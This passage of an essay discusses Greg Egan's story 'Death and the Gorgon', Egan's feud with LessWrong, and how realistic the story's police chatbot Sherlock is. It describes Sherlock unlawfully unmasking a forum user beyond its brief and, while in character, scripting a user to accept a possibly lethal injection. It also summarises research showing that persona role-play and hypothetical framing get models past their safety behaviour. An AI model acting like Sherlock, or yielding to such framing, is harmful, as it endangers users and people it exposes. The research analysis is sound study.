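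In January 2025, Davis asked whether it wasn't "at least credible" that future AI could be really powerful. By late 2026, that question is much easier to answer. In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls the two big open problems in optimization, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The same month, the forecasters of the AI Futures Project (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue instead that human and organizational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects, and they don't assume that automating AI research will end in superintelligence. But they also call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving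 quickly. Davis was right that powerful AI is at least credible, though none of this makes conquest likely.

Egan has said little in public that would show whether he has changed his mind. On *Greg Egan's Home Page*, which he revised in April 2026, he asks visitors not to send him "slabs of text disgorged by chatbots" for feedback, and he lists interviews and podcasts among other unwelcome requests. He evidently dislikes chatbot output, or at least receiving it, but this doesn't indicate what he expects from AI in ten years. He continues to publish fiction, including "Understudies" and "Spare Parts for the Mind" in 2025.

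### Nate Caplan's IQ

Disagreement about AI doesn't explain Egan's contempt. Davis wonders why Egan doesn't view the subculture more dispassionately, as people who share his interests but have reached somewhat different conclusions. The hostility goes back at least to Egan's 2010 novel *Zendegi*, which is about brain mapping and virtual reality and contains two parodies that LessWrong readers noticed at once. The opening post of a LessWrong thread, *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, quotes both.

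The first is Nate Caplan, who introduces himself to a scientist by announcing that his IQ is 160. He offers her half a million dollars, the same amount Vitrosophy charges, to make him the first person she uploads, or copies into software. He also directs her to his blog, Overpowering Falsehood, a play on the real blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson both wrote. The second is the Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project, a stand-in for Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. It promises an AI that will design a better successor, which will design a better one still, until "a being of truly God-like powers" emerges within weeks or hours. A billionaire gives the project his fortune in the hope of immortality. He dies disappointed, and five billion dollars goes to "padded salaries and empty verbiage."

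The reviewer quoted in the thread thought this satire was feeble because Egan was too nice to be nasty and not accurate enough to be a good mimic. The reviewer also noted the irony that Yudkowsky had called *Permutation City* "simply the best science-fiction book ever written" and said that *Diaspora* had affected his whole train of thought about the singularity, the point at which AI begins to improve itself beyond human control. Another member pointed out that the passage from *Diaspora* had struck Yudkowsky as an example of what shouldn't happen.

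The members who replied weren't especially hurt. One who had read the novel thought the portrait of Caplan was rather flattering and noted that Caplan is the project's rival. Another complained, much as Davis would fourteen years later, that Egan warns that creating minds from brain scans could go horribly wrong, but then ridicules a group that is trying to prevent AI from going horribly wrong. This member thought that Egan was viewing the group from a distance, and that if he came to a meetup he would find people who agreed with him about many basic issues.

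Egan seems to enjoy the quarrel. When someone on Twitter found it funny that the LessWrong crowd likes his books, he replied that they had noticed the mockery, but some still liked the "early, funny ones" from before "the cult" existed. "Early, funny ones" comes from Woody Allen's film *Stardust Memories*, in which admirers keep telling a director that they prefer his early, funny films.

### Why so hostile?

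Readers of Davis's review offered several explanations. The first reply attributed Egan's mockery to the narcissism of small differences, Freud's name for the way neighboring groups exaggerate whatever separates them. The commenter gave the feuds among the subculture's own factions as another example. Egan might reject this explanation, since he described Freud to Blackford as "an appalling pseudo-scientist." The two sides do share many beliefs, but their remaining differences aren't small. They disagree about whether a self-improving AI is likely to take over the world, which makes an enormous difference to what a person should do with a career or a fortune.

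The same commenter suggested that Egan treats anything that distracts people from political causes like Iran or Australia's handling of migrants as the enemy. That is unkind, but there is some truth in it. Egan told David Conyers (2009), in *Virtual Worlds and Imagined Futures*, that he began campaigning for refugees after Australian troops boarded a freighter that had rescued drowning asylum seekers. He wrote to and visited a few dozen people in outback detention centers, and for about four years he wrote very little fiction. In the 2011 argument over probabilities, someone posting under Egan's name sarcastically listed refugee support among the activities on which the fate of all sentient life "conspicuously does not hinge." Someone who had spent years on such work could reasonably resent being told that it hardly counts.

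Several readers thought that Egan was uncomfortable with his own fans. One called LessWrong largely his brainchild, by way of Yudkowsky, and guessed that he wanted to distance himself from what his ideas had become. Egan had already denied this, telling Blackford that it "doesn't bother me at all" if transhumanists enjoy his books, and that he would disagree with them just as strongly if he had never written a novel on a theme that interested them. He may be wrong about his own motives, but his coolness toward fans extends well beyond transhumanists. In Farr's *Piffle interview* (1997), before LessWrong existed, he described science fiction fandom as a big social club for which the fiction "is just the pretext."

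Other explanations concern the needs of fiction. One commenter said that a charity that prevents malaria deaths by buying bed nets improves the world but makes a dull villain. That explains why OG commits murder, but not why Egan chose this movement when he could have invented any kind of crooked charity. Another commenter thought that science fiction writers tend to give up grand speculation for commentary on the present, partly because critics respect commentary more. A reader answered that Egan's recent novels are as wild as ever, with worlds that have their own geometry or physics. Someone else fairly replied that these novels leave out uploading, immortality and artificial minds. Egan had announced a change of this kind in 1998, when he told O'Keeffe that *Diaspora* had probably taken him as far in that direction as he wanted to go.

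A commenter who pointed to the 2009 interview gave the best explanation, which is that Egan's objection is partly intellectual and partly a dislike of the attitudes and politics he sees among transhumanists. Egan told Blackford about an email from a transhumanist who thought it criminal that not every intelligent person in the world was working on uploading. The transhumanist wrote that anyone who failed to hasten it would have the blood of the dead on their hands. OG says almost the same thing about delays in settling space, so Egan may have had this correspondent in mind as well as Bostrom.

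Egan favors "universal immortality," so he wasn't objecting to the goal. He called the attitude "stupendously naive" because if cheap uploading arrived within ten years, the social and political upheaval could cause more bloodshed than an ordinary century. He was just as amazed by the proposal to hand the planet to a benign superintelligent AI as quickly as possible, in case a malign one enslaved us first. Cliff reasons this way in *Crystal Nights*, and his hurry makes him cruel. Egan seems to despise the certainty that a technology will solve everything, and the readiness to blame or use other people because of it. That is a better target than belief in powerful AI, so Beth's last line looks like a poor summary of his own case.

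Takács pointed out that many people close to effective altruism read Egan's far-future stories about AI, often for inspiration, and so "might be more amenable to critiques from the same source." Davis is some evidence for this, having read the satire closely and accepted much of it, though not the part about AI.

Davis likes the story, too, and says it would be petty to let a disagreement about AI spoil well-written fiction. Davis credits both Egan and LessWrong with teaching an ethos of humanism and clear thinking, which requires "a discerning loyalty to whatever was good" in an author or a group. In a footnote, Davis admits to preferring Egan's early novels, but says this is because the physics in the later ones is too hard, not because the early ones don't mock the cult.

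## Is the story's police chatbot a realistic picture of a language model?

Sherlock, the AI that Beth works with, is far from omnipotent. Its maker is called Learning Re Enforcement, a pun on reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by rewarding good results. In Egan's story, Sherlock talks fluently about anything and makes mistakes that would embarrass a rookie, but it also does much of the work of solving the case.

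### Sherlock at work

In the first scene, Ken tells Sherlock to throw away its assumptions, and it replies that trusting your opinions "would be like sticking a pin in an onion." The reply sounds like a proverb but means nothing, and Ken is delighted. Sherlock later writes a rap song about how the two of them would take a bullet for each other.

The chatbot starts badly as a detective. It guesses that a commercial rival brought down the vault, and cites the financial statements of all six cryonics companies as evidence. But all six are doing fine, so the statements don't suggest a motive for any of them.

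The chatbot is much better at searching. It finds Professor Dwyer's unfinished book about OG from a single sentence on a web page. On the cryonics forums, which Beth asked it only to monitor, it links Héritier to posts that Anna Grasso wrote under her own name eight or nine years earlier. It bases the match on her language and the people she talked to, and reports 99% confidence. Ken can't believe that the chatbot would break the law. Beth answers that a program can read every statute without understanding them or recognizing when it is breaking one, but she uses the information anyway.

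Sherlock is best at imitation. It analyzes the posts of the fifteen known lottery winners and shifts the three borrowed accounts toward the patterns the winners shared. Beth checks every post before it goes out. One persona, BayesianBae, only has to mention her "priors" (what she believed before seeing the evidence) ten times a day for everyone to know she's back. When OG's psychologist interviews one of the software applicants, an FBI program runs the applicant's face and voice while Sherlock supplies the words. The applicant says he would walk barefoot over broken glass to reach the future he wants. The avatar passes every detection tool the FBI has.

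### Whom does the story scold?

In *Comment on "Death and the Gorgon"*, Davis writes that "much of the moral" of the story seems meant to chide people who are overly impressed by ChatGPT. Ken is overly impressed by Sherlock. He calls it "he," thinks it is smarter than half the people he knows, and takes criticism of it personally.

But Sherlock is more useful in the plot than Beth's opinion of it suggests. She has evidently told Ken that it will never solve a case, and she won't credit it with finding Dwyer, since she might have found an expert like that herself. Yet she wouldn't have found Anna without Sherlock, and she admits that Ken could never have passed for a dying cryonics believer on his own. In the last scene she says that Sherlock's makers "gathered together a lot of useful tools" but packaged them badly, and that they should drop "the half-baked imitation of it being some kind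 of colleague."

Davis is right that Egan uses the story to scold people like Ken, but Ken's worst mistake is thinking that Sherlock is looking out for him, not overrating its abilities. Beth says she made a mistake too, because she might still spend a month in federal prison for acting on the unlawful identification.

Research offers some support for her complaint about the packaging. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) looked at people who ask chatbots for advice about everyday personal conflicts. When their questions treated the chatbot as human, the chatbots did not correct the assumption.

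### The injection

Hermes makes Ken leave his phone and watch behind and checks him for transmitters, but he misses an implant beside Ken's eardrum that carries Sherlock's voice. They walk to a bus shelter, where Hermes won't describe the job until Ken commits, and then produces a vial. Ken asks what's in it, and Hermes asks whether that matters. Ken says it does if it kills him on the spot. Hermes tells him it is drug-resistant hepatitis, which will speed up his death and rule out any miracle cure.

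Beth, listening from Colorado, demands that Castillo have Hermes arrested. Castillo says Ken knows how to signal for help and they should let him handle it. After a silence, Ken says, "Yeow, that was cold."

The FBI finds out only later that the vial held saline. Ken tells them he knew it was a bluff because some lottery winners had lived for years. Beth knows this is weak evidence, since the longest survivor lasted about two years and nothing connects that winner to a shooting. Ken later admits that he might have died.

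That night Beth logs into Sherlock's administrator account and compares Sherlock's script with the surveillance transcript. Ken improvised now and then but mostly repeated the script word for word. When he asked what DarkCardinal, the character he was playing, would do, Sherlock answered that DarkCardinal would think it over and then "go ahead and take the injection." Beth concludes that Sherlock had "no real conception of what might happen if its words were acted on."

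In the comments on the review, Davis called this a "pretty realistic" way for a language model to fail. A human colleague wouldn't nudge Ken into injecting himself, but a model roughly as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the story appeared, probably wouldn't keep track of the consequences when prompted to write DarkCardinal's dialogue.

One reader disagreed, saying it doesn't take long-term thinking to know that injecting a deadly virus might be deadly. The reader expected Anthropic's model Claude to get this right. If so, the story's moral is only that you shouldn't make friends with Sherlock in particular.

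Another reader attributed the answer to how the question was asked. The reader said that if you told Claude you were posing as a cultist and asked whether to inject a deadly virus, it would tell you not to. If you only asked what the cultist would do, it would say that he'd inject it, because you hadn't asked for advice. A further comment compared this to asking someone whether a member of the Peoples Temple would have drunk the poison when Jim Jones ordered it in 1978, a question that even a good friend could answer yes to.

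The comparison with a question about 1978, which puts no one in danger, leaves out the syringe in front of Ken. If he asked a friend for a prediction at that moment, the friend would give it and add a warning. Sherlock could have done the same without spoiling the act, since only Ken can hear Sherlock.

Even so, the reader who blamed the question explains the scene better than Beth does. DarkCardinal is dying and wants the prize, so Sherlock is probably right about what he would do. The answer is dangerous only for Ken, who is healthy. Since Ken mostly repeats the script, Sherlock may well have written Ken's line about being killed on the spot. If so, Sherlock could produce the relevant fact but didn't apply it to Ken. A program may be able to write such a line without understanding it, as Beth could reply, but one that understood the danger perfectly and answered only the question it was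 asked would have given Ken the same answer.

Davis's contrast between Sherlock and a human colleague also needs qualifying. Castillo is human, hears the whole conversation, and lets Ken go ahead. She doesn't tell him to do it, but she has a much better idea of the risk than Sherlock does.

### What models do in character

One commenter pointed out that people often get language models to break their rules by asking them to play someone who would, and that this trick works on Ken in the story. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona were at first more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models without one. They were also more likely to refuse harmless requests. As the conversation went on, they refused more of the harmful requests and returned toward their usual behavior.

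The wording of a request can also affect how a model responds. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that calling a request hypothetical cut outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. In a broader test on 35 models, only 21 of 140 framing effects were statistically significant, but the hypothetical version raised compliance by as much as 30 points in a few models. This gives some support to the reader who blamed the question, because "What would DarkCardinal do?" is also hypothetical. But these experiments used harmful requests, whereas Ken is in danger himself and isn't asking for anything harmful.

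*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to Ken's. Three models played a menacing character in a game, with instructions to stay in character but also to respect the player's safety signals. Another model took the part of the player. Qwen3-32B overrode the safety signals in 58% of conversations and Gemma4-31B in 62%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to make the opposite mistake and broke character in 73%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the method searches for situations in which models fail.

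The first two models behaved somewhat like Sherlock, and the Claude model more as the first reader expected. But the Claude model is small, and quitting a game is different from noticing that a user is about to hurt himself. The simulated players also gave signals, unlike Ken. None of this research tests a model that feeds lines to a person in physical danger, so Davis's claim remains a plausible guess, though a better one for some models than for others.

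*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of role-play companions, states that keeping a persona consistent should never come before the user's safety, a rule Sherlock breaks. The study followed 102 users for two weeks. Those who were already depressed, lonely or anxious felt better while they were chatting, but some became more depressed after they stopped. Ken has a family and a job he likes, so he isn't a typical case, though Beth wonders how he would cope if the county didn't renew Sherlock's license.

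### Is it naive to treat a chatbot as a person?

One commenter described reading ChatGPT "Orphanogenesis," the chapter of Egan's *Diaspora* in which a new software mind becomes self-aware, "to help her understand herself." The commenter also accused other people of wanting to justify enslaving digital people. Davis replied that Egan is reacting to exactly this kind of enthusiast, who assumes that language models are digital people "because they talk."

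In a footnote to the reply, Davis said that language models are like uploaded minds in at least some ways, and that their welfare could conceivably matter morally. But taking a chatbot's words about itself literally is the wrong way to find out whether it does.

Another commenter thought that Davis's reply bordered on a straw man. This commenter's gut feeling was also that language models aren't people. But they converse as intelligently as some humans, and nobody has an objective test of who counts as a person. If we can dismiss them as obviously not people, we could keep doing so until we met the replicants of *Blade Runner*, artificial humans who weep about dying.

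This is a reasonable worry, but it doesn't refute Davis, who left the larger question open and was answering someone who really did treat ChatGPT as a person. It is a stronger objection to the story. The narrator says that Sherlock has "absolutely no conception of what a movie was" and has merely digested internet chatter. Egan fears making conscious software suffer, so he needs some way of telling when software understands or feels anything, and the story doesn't offer one.

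Davis also objected to the phrase "its own statistical tables," which Beth uses for the source of Sherlock's imitations, saying that nobody familiar with the technology would write it. A language model calculates the likely next word using billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than looking words up in a table. Beth, a county sheriff, could understandably make this mistake, but Davis took the phrase as a sign that Egan hadn't kept up with the technology.

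### Google and the wrong Greg Egan

The commenter who blamed the narcissism of small differences was gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI. In the same comment, gwern accused Egan of "mathematician crankery," citing a page about Google on Egan's website that supposedly "disproves AI."

Egan's quarrel with Google began in August 2012. *Google, the stupidity amplifier* (Nielsen Hayden, 2012) reported that the search engine was showing a short biography of the novelist beside a photograph of a different Gregory Egan, a professor at Monash University. The novelist, who keeps his own picture off the web, wrote in the discussion that the photograph had disappeared for a while only because a Spanish blogger had deleted a copy of it. Google's software then found the professor's picture on the university's own site and repeated the mistake, which Egan guessed was "what they call 'machine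 learning.'"

Egan's anger struck gwern as a rigid misunderstanding of search engines, which are supposed to show the best results available and let the user judge them. Davis replied that Egan was complaining about the official-looking panel, which combined facts about one man with a picture of another. Davis describes the 2012 dispute fairly, but Egan's complaint has always been somewhat broader. On his home page, Egan still blames "the idiots at Google" and click-bait sites for the pictures of half a dozen other men that people can find labeled with his name.

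Davis and his commenters also disagreed about what Egan had said about AI. In 2016 Egan called it laughable to think that Google would ever use its "relentlessly over-hyped" AI to make sense of information on the web. Davis pointed out that this is a forecast about one company's technology, not an argument that machines can't think. Another commenter answered that the forecast had failed, since Google's Gemini seemed perfectly able to make sense of web pages. Davis agreed, but insisted that making an overconfident prediction didn't make Egan a crank.

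Davis was right about this. Plenty of sensible people underestimated language models in 2016. By 2024 Egan seems to have partly changed his mind, at least for fiction, because Sherlock does what Google had failed to do for him. It reads scattered web pages, works out which are about the same person, and finds the right Anna Grasso.

### How close is the technology now?

Davis placed the story "twenty minutes into the future," and judged that real assistants and deepfakes "aren't quite there yet, but don't seem too far off." The assistants arrived almost at once, when OpenAI released deep research in February 2025, a month after the review. This tool reads the web for several minutes and writes a report with citations. Google had released a similar tool in December 2024. By late 2026, little that Sherlock does at Ken's desk would surprise anyone, because assistants can routinely follow a lead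 across many websites or imitate a writer from samples.

Live video avatars are also ordinary products now. Companies such as Tavus and HeyGen sell avatars that hold conversations in real time using words from a language model, as the FBI's fake applicant does. In April 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that one of its researchers, who had no experience in image manipulation, created a fake identity for live job interviews in 70 minutes on a five-year-old computer. Egan's avatar faces a much harder test, because it has to convince a clinical psychologist and pass every detection tool the FBI owns. This may be the only respect in which the story's technology is still slightly ahead of what exists.
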